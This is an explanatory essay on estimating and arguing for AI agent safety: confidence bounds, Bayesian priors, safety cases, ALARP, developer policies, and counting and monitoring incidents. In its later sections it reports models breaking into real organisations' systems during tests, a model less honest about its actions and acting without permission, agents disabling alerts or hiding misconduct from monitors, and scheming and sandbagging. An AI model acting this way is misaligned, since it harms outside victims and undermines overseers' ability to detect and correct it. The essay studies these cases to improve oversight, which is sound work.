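Bishop and colleagues also work through a small test programme with an 80% prior confidence and a 90% target, which again gives k = 3. The company runs one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. By then it has 13 vehicle-months without an accident, which justify another 39. Nine cars would take 4.3 months to complete them.

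For ordinary cars on public roads, they do not expect anyone to be very confident that accidents are impossible. The company can instead rely on its confidence that the accident rate is below some very low figure, as long as the fleet drives so little that accidents at that rate would add almost nothing to the risk.

They suggest that the argument applies to the early deployment of any system, so a developer could use it for an AI agent. Suppose the developer is 90% confident that the agent's incident rate is no higher than one in 100 million, and has 10,000 clean test runs. At each stage, the developer allows three times as many new runs as it has already seen.

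| Clean runs so far | New runs in the next stage | Worst-case chance of an incident in that stage |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 4.9% |
| 40,000 | 120,000 | 5.0% |
| 160,000 | 480,000 | 5.4% |
| 640,000 | 1.92 million | 6.7% |
| 2.56 million | 7.68 million | 12% |

The risk rises in the later stages because even a rate of one in 100 million begins to matter over millions of runs. To continue beyond the first few stages at a risk of 5%, the developer would have to take smaller steps or find evidence for a lower rate.

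Staging limits the damage if the developer's confidence was misplaced. An agent with a true incident rate of one in 20,000 has a 61% chance of passing the 10,000 tests. It then has a 78% chance of causing an incident in the next 30,000 runs. That incident would probably stop the release long before the agent was running in a billion people's sessions, but outsiders may still bear the harm from it.

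A single accident invalidates the argument, because it disproves the claim that accidents are impossible. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on. If a car should have less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 is a strong sign that something is wrong. Later, even an acceptable car will have accidents, so the company will need a different method. After an update, the company must also show that the new version is at least as safe as the old one before relying on the old version's record.

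A developer can gather some of the early evidence without putting anyone at risk. Herd and colleagues describe running a component in shadow mode, where it processes real inputs alongside the working system but its outputs have no effect. Shadow mode works better for a camera system that labels objects than for an agent, because an agent's later actions depend on the effects of its earlier ones.

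### Getting a probability from a safety case

All these calculations need a prior, such as the 90% figure. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) suggests taking it from the safety case. If the top claim is that the system has no faults, confidence in that claim can serve as the prior for conservative Bayesian inference.

Barrett and colleagues applied the Assurance 2.0 method to AI and found it hard to reach a high level of confidence. One claim in their example is that a developer would need at most seven days to detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline. The developer would have to detect the attack within a day, revise the safety case within five days, and withdraw the model within one more. Barrett and colleagues assigned illustrative probabilities to the evidence for each step and to the assumptions behind it. For detection, they gave the evidence 60% and the assumptions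 80%.

They multiplied all seven probabilities, assuming the claims were independent, and got about 17%. They also added up the doubts, which came to 150%, so the lower limit on confidence was zero. If a developer started with 17% confidence that incidents were impossible, the worst-case chance of an incident after 10,000 clean runs would be about 8 × 10⁻⁵, twenty times higher than if they had started with 90%.

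Both methods also give a safety case a lower score when it spells out more of its assumptions, because each extra claim adds some doubt. Barrett and colleagues suggest that separate lines of evidence for the same claim could raise the score, provided they rely on sufficiently different mechanisms.

The individual probabilities are hard to obtain too. Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Their panel consisted of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, playing 40 kinds of expert. On 100 past questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities matched how often events happened more closely than the site users' probabilities did.

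They then asked the panel about possible flaws in a cyber safety case. The panel gave a 69% probability that serious attacks might stay undisclosed and a 19% probability that models would scheme to get round fine-tuning. Over ten repetitions, each estimate typically varied by about five percentage points. That makes the method repeatable, but copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right.

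Barrett and colleagues are cautious about the resulting numbers. They note that Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the method, would use the numbers to compare arguments or decide where more work is needed, but give little weight to the absolute values. They also cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 viewed such calculations negatively and only one positively. In their own trial, they found that producing the estimates improved the safety case even though the estimates were doubtful.

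### Bengio's bound on harm

Yoshua Bengio and collaborators have used Bayesian reasoning to judge individual actions instead of a long-run incident rate. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on their 2025 paper, describes an AI system that considers many theories of how the world works and updates the probability of each as it makes observations. Before the system acts, a guardrail calculates how likely the action is to cause harm under each theory that is still plausible. It blocks the action if the highest of these probabilities exceeds a limit.

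Bengio and collaborators prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest estimate from any plausible theory. The result holds at every step, even if the observations are not independent. It relies on Ville's inequality, which also lets a developer check a betting-based test after every run.

The proof requires the true theory to be among those the system considers, with a prior probability above zero. Suppose that, under every theory considered, copying a file is harmless unless the file contains a password. If an attacker can also exploit an ordinary file, every theory will underestimate the danger, and choosing the most cautious one will not help. The commentary argues that the condition is circular for a system with a wide range of uses, because checking it would mean establishing that the system understands the world well enough to avoid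 harm, which is the problem the bound was meant to solve. Bengio and collaborators state the condition and leave the problem to future work.

### When the prior does most of the work

Critics of Bayesian safety claims object that the prior largely determines the answer when there are few data. An expert who starts with 90% confidence that an agent cannot fail needs 39,000 clean runs to bring the worst-case chance of failure down to one in a million, while a colleague who starts with 10% needs 1.1 million. Nobody can tell from the first 39,000 runs which of them is right, because an agent with a true failure rate of one in a million would complete them without an incident 96% of the time. In their work on driverless vehicles, Bishop and colleagues accept that confidence about far more operation than anyone has observed must come mostly from earlier beliefs.

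Prior beliefs about a system's reliability can be badly wrong. Bishop and colleagues mention that early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. The first version of the control system for the Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it. Both had been through expensive development and checking. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that people who estimate probabilities well, such as weather forecasters and bookmakers, make predictions daily and soon learn whether they were right, whereas software experts see few products and rarely learn those products' true failure rates. They add that there is no scientific basis for converting a list of good development practices into a particular failure rate.

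High prior confidence is easiest to defend for a simple system. The expert in the 2011 paper might believe that a system is perfect because it does very little and engineers have formally verified parts of it. No one can say this of an agent built on a large language model. A developer might instead appeal to its record with earlier systems. If it had no view beforehand about how often its systems are free of serious faults, eight faultless systems in a row would give it 90% confidence that the ninth would be faultless too. Few AI companies could point to such a record, and one whose agents have broken into another company's computers would have to start with much lower confidence. As Strigini and Povyakalo note, even a record of eight such systems is uncertain evidence, because a long period without failures does not prove that a product has no faults.

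Supporters of the Bayesian approach reply that nobody makes these decisions without prior beliefs. A company that puts its first driverless car on a public road has already decided that the car is unlikely to hit anyone. If the company states that belief as a number, a regulator can challenge it, and conservative inference shows how much of the final claim depends on it. Zhao's thesis, *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, adds that regulators can use even a result too conservative to support approval as a warning against claims that rest on looser reasoning.

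This reply justifies making the prior explicit, but does not make a high prior credible. A regulator could address this by setting the prior itself. If it let developers of AI agents start with at most 10% confidence that incidents were impossible, they would need 1.1 million clean runs to bring the worst-case chance of an incident on the next run down to one in a million. Starting at 50% would cut the number of runs to about a quarter, but a developer would first have to persuade the regulator with evidence about the agent's design or safeguards. According to Bishop and colleagues, British nuclear regulators already require both proof that safety software was produced to a high standard and independent checks that include statistical testing.

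## The case for arguing from capabilities and safeguards, without a single rate

Bayesian methods still produce one figure for the whole system, and for a new AI agent much of that figure may come from a prior that nobody can check. Instead of relying on an overall incident rate, a developer could argue from what the agent cannot do, which safeguards would stop it from doing harm, and how far the damage could spread if those safeguards failed.

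The main reason to argue without a single rate is to avoid false precision. Suppose an agent can cause incidents in two ways. It misreads its instructions about once in a million runs, and engineers have enough data to know this rate to within a factor of two. It might also break out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs, and estimates of how often range from once in a billion runs to once in 10,000. The total is then somewhere between 0.5 and 102 incidents per million runs. A developer who reported "about one in a million" would be hiding the uncertainty about sandbox escapes.

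In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) expect many quantitative methods from older industries to struggle with advanced AI because its behaviour is so uncertain. Buhl and colleagues think the problem is partly one of timing. In their view, early safety cases may have to state their objectives in words, or as limits on capabilities, and developers should move towards measuring risk directly as their methods improve.

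### Four kinds of argument

Buhl and colleagues describe three ways to argue that a system is safe enough. A developer can estimate the risk directly, compare the system with another one, or show that it follows accepted guidelines. For estimating risk directly, they borrow four kinds of argument from *Safety Cases*, a 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and colleagues. The table applies these four kinds to an agent that might break into other people's computers.

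| Argument | Claim about the agent | Example of a result that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | It lacks the skill to break in, even if it tries | It breaks into a similar computer in a test |
| Control | It may try, but its safeguards would stop it | It gets past the safeguards in a test |
| Trustworthiness | It could break in, but reliably does not | It tries to when it believes nobody is watching |
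| Deference | Other AI systems have verified that it will not cause serious harm | Those systems approve an agent that testers have made unsafe |

Inability arguments are the most developed. The developer chooses a set of capability thresholds, explains why a system below them could not cause unacceptable harm, and tests whether the system is below them. The developer must also allow for later improvements. The sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues includes a margin for a year of expected gains from better prompts and supporting software, and for some further training. Once the system has used up this margin, the developer must write a new safety case. Like an upper confidence bound, the margin leaves room for error, but it comes from a forecast and has no confidence level.

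These arguments stop working when systems become capable enough. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra system might have reached a critical level of cyber capability, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI confirmed this in September in its post *Path to Astra*. A developer can hardly argue that such a system cannot break into computers.

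The other three arguments have weaker foundations. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers had no well-established methods for supporting them. If a system can recognise when it is being tested, developers may also need evidence from its internal workings or its training, but they do not yet understand either well enough to provide that evidence.

Control arguments have a statistical advantage, because testers can make the dangerous event happen as often as they like. If they tell the agent to escape from its sandbox and it fails in 300 independent attempts, the 95% upper bound on its chance of success is about 1% per attempt. Like a probability of failure on demand, this figure does not depend on how often the agent would try to escape in ordinary use. At that bound, an agent that tried once in 10,000 runs would escape about once in a million runs, and one that tried on every run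 would escape about once in a hundred. A developer who cannot estimate how often the agent would try can assume that it tries on every run and check whether the sandbox is still strong enough.

### Criticism from established safety practice

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York compare AI safety cases with those in older industries. British nuclear regulators formally introduced the safety case in 1965, and engineers have since started writing it during design and kept it up to date until the system goes out of use. AI researchers have mostly written about the decision to release a finished model. The York researchers think this leads developers to argue that a model is safe because they found nothing wrong with it at the end.

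They contrast this with aviation, where aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design. A test such as a simulated bird strike is only one step in the safety argument. For an AI model, the equivalent decisions would include which data to leave out of training and whether to adopt a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

An upper confidence bound from a pre-release test does not explain why incidents were rare. Three million runs without an incident show that an agent rarely caused one under the test conditions. But if the reason was that the agent had no internet access, the result will not hold once someone connects it. When a safety case states the reason, engineers can also tell which changes would invalidate the argument.

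Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They take the term from Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. They also find signs of weak reasoning in existing examples of AI safety cases. One template for a cyber safety case includes the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, and supports it with test evidence but no argument for why the evidence is enough.

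Another problem is deciding which harms to include. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. But a model that has learned the wrong goal might do minor harm in one setting and enormous harm in another. Feakins and colleagues ask whether this fault counts as a hazard only once it could cause a catastrophe, and who should decide. A developer has to answer the same question before counting incidents.

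Their own method begins with a list of hazards. The developer removes each hazard if it can, and otherwise makes it less likely or less harmful. The risk owner, who has formal responsibility, then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, called residual risk, or spend more on reducing it. In one example, a model has learned facts relevant to chemical and biological weapons, and its training data are too large for developers to remove all such facts. The developer uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, then trains it to reason about safety rules before answering. The risk owner may also have to accept that training with human feedback makes the model flatter its users more.

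Numbers can support individual steps of the argument. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, in which training of the second kind cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. This is good evidence that the training helped. It does not give the rate of scheming in ordinary use, but the argument does not depend on that rate.

The paper ends with a sample safety case for two hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that hides its real aims. It divides the argument for each into measures taken during development, at deployment and afterwards. The evidence comes from published research on various systems, so the example shows how to organise an argument but does not test whether the method would expose an unsafe model.

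The two groups also disagree less than the criticism suggests. Buhl and colleagues recommend building the safety case during development and revising it after release. For instance, if the case relies on a model refusing a certain share of harmful requests, the developer should track the share it actually refuses in use. They acknowledge that even in older industries there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

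### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety regulation combines a numerical limit with judgement through a principle called ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". For nuclear plants, it covers risks between the limits of a one in a million and a one in 10,000 yearly chance of death. The test is whether the cost of a further precaution would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

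Suppose that a plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a yearly risk of death of one in 50,000, which is between the two limits. The expected number of deaths is 0.02 a year. A new valve would halve the risk and so prevent 0.2 deaths over 20 years. If the authorities value preventing a death at £2 million, the valve is worth £400,000. At a price of £600,000, it would fail an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, but the plant would probably have to install it, because a cost 1.5 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. At £20 million, or 50 times the benefit, the plant could refuse. Between those prices, the regulator has to use its judgement. If the risk had been one in 5,000, the plant would have been over the upper limit and could not have refused because of the cost.

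Under a simple threshold rule, a developer has no reason to improve an agent that has passed. Suppose the limit is one incident in 100,000 runs, and the agent completes 3 million runs without an incident, which gives an upper bound of one in a million. The agent passes easily, but under ALARP the developer would still have to consider a second monitor that costs one cent per run and would stop half of all incidents. If the true rate is at the upper bound, the monitor prevents one incident in every 2 million runs, at a cost of $20,000. If an incident does $1 million of damage, the developer should clearly install the monitor.

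But if the true rate is a hundred times lower, each prevented incident costs $2 million, and the developer has a better case for refusing. The developer cannot tell from the clean record which rate is right. ALARP therefore relies less on a single pass mark, but the developer still needs some estimate of the incident rate to judge whether a safeguard is worth its cost.

Extreme harms make this comparison harder. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, multiplying probability by severity would seem to give an infinite risk. They suggest that ALARP eases the problem because the risk owner can still decide that further precautions are disproportionate. But a literally infinite harm would justify any precaution, however expensive, so the risk owner would have to give extinction a finite value or decide on other grounds.

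### What AI developers require

OpenAI expresses its main conditions for release in words. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model with "Critical" capability, it must also minimize them sufficiently during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In August 2026, the company said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal.

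Feakins and colleagues compare capability levels of this kind to safety integrity levels, such as the four in IEC 61508. But safety integrity levels limit how often equipment may fail, whereas OpenAI's levels describe how dangerous a model could be, and people judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for an earlier decision, whether to continue a training run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The guidelines cover only training, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

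Under OpenAI's proposed principles for frontier AI training, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of a run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically.

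The guidelines do include one kind of threshold that could be numerical. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and to set "specific blocking thresholds", though the newspaper gives no values. Such a threshold concerns whether test results can be trusted. If a model exceeded it, any incident rate measured in tests would be in doubt. A model could still cause incidents often while staying below it.

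On 18 November OpenAI described how it applies safeguards at each stage, from research to employee use to public release. During training, when it is least sure of a model's behaviour, it relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring. It cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet and has teams of its strongest models try to get out. Once a model has wider access, the company depends more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system. A model moves to the next stage only if reviewers, informed by tests of each protection, judge that the protections together are sufficient for what it can do and reach.

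Anthropic also relies on argument. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the third version of the company's safety policy, adopted in February 2026. Every three to six months, the company publishes a risk report covering how its models could cause harm, the evidence, the safeguards and its analysis of the remaining risk. Executives, the board and the trust that helps govern the company can each block major advances in capability. In thezvi's reading, the basic standard is a "strong argument", the company can change the policy at any time, and outsiders mostly have to trust the company.

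In an outside review of one of these reports, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A reviewer who rejected the method behind an upper confidence bound would have to reject the figure too, whereas a reviewer who rejected part of a broader argument could still reach the same conclusion by another route. That makes the conclusion more robust if the second route is sound, but also harder to overturn.

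### Severity without frequency in legal frameworks

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a separate document published in May, explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might evade oversight. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, it defines systemic risk in terms of foreseeable events that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident.

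This definition specifies how bad an event must be but not how often one may happen. The sample objective from Buhl and colleagues sets both a number of deaths and a yearly probability. To compare OpenAI's definition with an upper confidence bound, a regulator or the company would first have to add a maximum frequency, a unit of exposure and a confidence level. A maximum frequency would fit more easily into the EU code, which calls for risk thresholds and a safety margin. But a threshold can also describe a capability, so a developer can have one without estimating how often incidents occur.

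### Whether an argument without a number can fail

Critics object that a developer can stretch words such as "sufficient" to fit almost any result. Two companies could disagree about whether the same evidence is sufficient and both claim to have followed their policies. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases, accept much of this. They warn that inadequate cases will sometimes pass because review is subjective, and that a regulator may find it easier to do favours for a company. Specific rules are usually public and easy to check, while a safety case may be long, technical and partly secret.

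Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, goes further and argues that safety cases are bad for a developer's thinking. Feakins and colleagues report that he would rather companies focus on gathering evidence about the risk. They reply that a good safety case involves doing this throughout development, and that his criticism applies to cases written at the end to justify a release.

Adding more requirements does not remove the need for judgement. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi praises OpenAI's training guidelines but doubts that following all of them would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. A developer could meet every requirement and still miss a danger that nobody thought to list. An incident rate would help only if that danger occurred in the runs that were counted.

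Without an incident-rate limit, a company can still decide not to release a system. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after it did worse than its predecessor in alignment tests. The newer model was less honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI was comparing two systems, which is one of the three approaches Buhl and colleagues describe. However, OpenAI chose the standard and made the decision itself, so the case does not show that the same approach would restrain a company determined to release.

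Supporters reply that a number is no more reliable than the assumptions behind it. Suppose a developer claims a yearly risk of one in ten million by multiplying three estimates: a 1% chance that someone tries a certain attack with its model, a 0.1% chance that the safeguards fail, and a 1% chance that the attack then succeeds. If each estimate is too low by a factor of five, the true risk is 125 times higher, or about one in 80,000. No one could detect that error from any feasible record of attacks, even though the claim looks easier to test than "sufficiently minimized".

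A number that a company measures directly can also be hard to check. On 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before their models cross agreed capability thresholds (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model. To measure capability, OpenAI suggested using other tests alongside perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its published values with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

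How easily evidence can refute a claim depends more on how specific the claim is than on whether it contains a number. "No training run can reach the internet" contains no number, yet a single run can refute it. One did in September, when an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's restrictions and queried a public chatbot. A claim of at most one incident in a million runs is harder to refute, because one incident could be bad luck. The hardest claims to refute are near the top of the argument, where a developer concludes that all its safeguards together are enough.

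A developer could make those claims more testable by stating in advance which results would defeat them, as the table of four arguments does for the agent. Regulators could also use specific rules for risks that experts understand well and safety cases for the newest systems, as Buhl and colleagues suggest, with rules gradually replacing safety cases as best practice becomes clear. One of those rules could limit the rate of incidents that developers know how to define and count.

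## Can incidents be counted completely?

An upper confidence bound allows for chance in the sample but assumes the incident count is correct, and developers can miscount. On 30 July 2026, the AI developer Anthropic reported that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not discover any of them until late July.

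### Three incidents or six

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model that was supposed to attack a simulated target entered a real organisation's systems instead. Four of these runs affected the same organisation and the other two each affected a different one, so Anthropic counts three incidents.

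Dividing the Poisson numerators for three and six events by the number of runs gives two different 95% upper bounds:

three incidents: 7.75 / 141,006 = 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ per run

six runs: 11.84 / 141,006 = 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ per run

These are about one in 18,000 and one in 12,000. With a threshold of 7 × 10⁻⁵, a developer would pass by counting organisations and fail by counting runs.

The right unit depends on what the threshold is meant to limit. If a regulator derived it from the number of victims society would tolerate, the relevant count is three. If it limits the chance that a run goes wrong, the relevant count is six, but the bound of 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ is then too low, because the Poisson formula assumes independent events and the four runs against one organisation all used the same test scenario. A rough correction treats the six runs as three independent groups averaging two runs each, which gives 2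 × 7.75 / 141,006, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. Even this figure is uncertain, because three groups are too few to estimate the average size reliably.

Exposure also needs to be defined, because the bound depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic does not report how many of the 141,006 runs had a working internet connection. If only 10,000 did, the bound for those runs would be 7.75 in 10,000, fourteen times the bound for all runs.

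### What counts as an incident

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 suspected the same but convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

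A developer could define an incident as a model attacking a system that it knows to be real. Only Opus 4.7's four runs would then count, and the bound would be 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ if they are counted as one incident because they affected one organisation, or 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ if each run is counted separately. This definition might suit a claim about a model's intentions, but not a claim about the danger to outsiders, because they suffer the same damage whatever the model believed.

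METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* shows how much severity matters too. It catalogues 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and grades each for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would take to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from staying within the task's bounds to resisting an active investigation or a shutdown attempt.

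Suppose a developer had found the same cases in a million runs. The table shows how the upper bound would change with the definition of an incident.

| Definition of an incident | Cases | 95% upper bound per million runs |
|---|---|---|
| Any case in the catalogue | 44 | 57 |
| The agent both overreached and deceived | 25 | 35 |
| The agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review | 5 | 10.5 |
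| The agent effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence | 0 | 3.0 |

The broadest definition gives a bound 19 times as high as the narrowest. A developer who chose the definition after seeing the cases could therefore meet a much stricter threshold without making the agent any safer.

The catalogue cannot be used to calculate an incident rate, because METR did not draw the cases from a known number of runs. It took 24 from public documents, and two companies' submissions came anonymously. The other 18 came from its own tests, where it found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and kept those it considered most interesting. METR also cannot rule out that companies failed to catch or report much more severe incidents.

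METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the cases within each tier, and that model was responsible for seven of the cases. An independent grader would be better if a company's licence depended on the result.

### Incidents that come to light late

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and identified all three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. A developer that relied on complaints from victims would have missed both of those incidents.

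Before the review, the same 141,006 runs would have given a count of zero and a bound of 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. With a threshold of 3 × 10⁻⁵, the system would have passed before the review and failed after it, although neither the models nor the runs had changed. A count of zero may therefore mean only that nobody has searched the runs carefully.

The count could still have risen after July. Irregular, the testing company involved, said its own investigation was continuing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*. Anthropic was also discussing an outside review in which METR would have access to all the transcripts. One more incident would raise the bound from 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.5 × 10⁻⁵. A safety case should therefore give the date and method of the last search for incidents, and the developer should recalculate the bound whenever a later search finds more.

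### Correcting for missed incidents

Recall is the share of real incidents that a monitor or review detects. Suppose that it detects each incident with probability r, independently of the others. If the expected number of real incidents is μ, the expected number of detected ones is rμ. The Poisson calculation puts an upper bound on rμ, so dividing by r gives an upper bound on μ. For Anthropic's three incidents, a recall of 80% would raise the bound to

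5.5 × 10⁻⁵ / 0.8 = 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ per run.

A recall of 50% would raise the bound to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, and a recall of 10% would raise it to 5.5 × 10⁻⁴. The developer should use the lowest credible recall, because overestimating recall makes the bound too low.

A developer can measure recall by planting known incidents and counting how many the monitor detects. If it detects 80 out of 100, the best estimate is 80%, but the 95% lower bound is only about 72%. Because the incident count and the recall are both uncertain, the developer can allow a 2.5% chance of error for each to keep the total to 5%. The numerator for three incidents rises to 8.77, the lower bound on recall falls to about 71%, and the final bound is 8.8 × 10⁻⁵.

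Planted incidents measure a monitor's recall only for the kinds of incident that testers thought to plant. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, but has not published the detection rates, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*. A monitor that detects most of these could still miss a new kind of misbehaviour.

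Recall also depends on where the monitors are running. Diario TI reports that the Hugging Face incident began in cybersecurity tests for which OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors. The monitors' recall for those tests was therefore zero, however well they worked elsewhere.

A very large record can make up for poor recall. In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor that used its GPT-5.4 Thinking model to check employees' sessions with coding agents. The monitor reviewed each session after it ended and passed suspicious cases to people (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). It had covered tens of millions of sessions in five months (Ellis, 2026, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*). About 1,000 sessions triggered a moderate alert, many of them because of deliberate tests, and none triggered the most severe kind.

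Counting zero severe incidents in 20 million sessions gives a bound of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per session if the monitor misses none. Allowing for missed incidents, the bound stays below one in a million if the monitor's recall is above 15%. But recall has to be that high for each kind of severe incident. If the monitor cannot recognise one kind at all, the 20 million sessions provide no evidence about that kind.

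Some sessions may also escape review. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's monitoring in July and August. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the internal coding traffic the monitoring should have covered between May and July might have gone unreviewed. If the gaps were random, the developer could leave those sessions out of the exposure, which would raise the bound by a ninth. If incidents were more common in the unreviewed sessions, the correction would have to be larger, and the developer could not tell from the reviewed sessions how much larger.

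An agent's own behaviour can also lower recall. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent that switched off security alerts because it interpreted a user's request not to send Slack messages as covering the alerts too. After such an incident, a monitor may miss later ones.

Training can have a similar effect. If a model earns less reward when its written reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping. OpenAI has seen agents do this, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, so it leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample. A developer that penalizes flagged samples could see its incident count fall because its monitors had become less effective. Either way, developers should measure recall again for each new model.

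### Random audits of unflagged activity

A random audit can reveal kinds of incident that a monitor was not designed to detect. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a multi-layer monitoring system that starts with activation probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. OpenAI is still checking whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends a random 5% of the activity they do not flag to the next layer, an AI reviewer. NDTV Profit adds that OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement-learning runs and all internal use of Codex, its coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to this reviewer.

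Suppose that the probes leave a million sessions unflagged, and the developer audits a random 50,000 of them without finding a missed incident. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate of missed incidents is

3 / 50,000 = 6 × 10⁻⁵ per session.

This result is consistent with as many as 60 missed incidents among the million sessions. If the audit had found one missed incident, the best estimate would be 20 in the million, and the upper bound would be about 95. To lower the upper bound to one in a million, the developer would have to audit 3 million sessions and find no missed incidents. At a 5% sampling rate, that would require 60 million unflagged sessions.

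The missed incidents can easily account for most of the total bound. If the monitor had also caught three incidents over roughly the same million sessions, these would contribute 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ at 97.5% confidence. The audit would contribute 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ at the same confidence, or almost 90% of the combined bound of 8.3 × 10⁻⁵. A better monitor would hardly lower this figure unless the developer also did a larger audit.

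Auditors can use their time better by concentrating on sessions where an incident is possible. If only 100,000 of the million sessions had internet access, the developer could draw all 50,000 audited sessions from those. If the audit found no incidents, the upper bound on the incident rate would be 6 × 10⁻⁵ for the connected sessions. Averaged over the full million, the bound would be 6 × 10⁻⁶, assuming that the other sessions could not cause an incident. That assumption can be wrong, as it was when Anthropic believed that the test environments had no internet connection. An audit planned on that belief could have left out the runs that needed checking.

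The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every incident in its sample. Another AI model reviews OpenAI's 5% sample, and it can make mistakes too. If that model caught 80% of the incidents in the sample, the bound would rise from 6 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.5 × 10⁻⁵. If it missed the same kinds of incidents as the probes, the audit would not find the incidents it was meant to find.

### False alarms from automated judges

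Developers can make a monitor more sensitive, but it will also flag more harmless sessions. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested several AI models as auditors on agent transcripts that METR's human reviewers had already labelled. When the auditors wrongly flagged 5% of harmless transcripts, the best ones caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on a task, and about 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Testers had typically produced the sandbagging by instructing a model to sabotage its task, so the auditors could catch a different share of cases that arise naturally.

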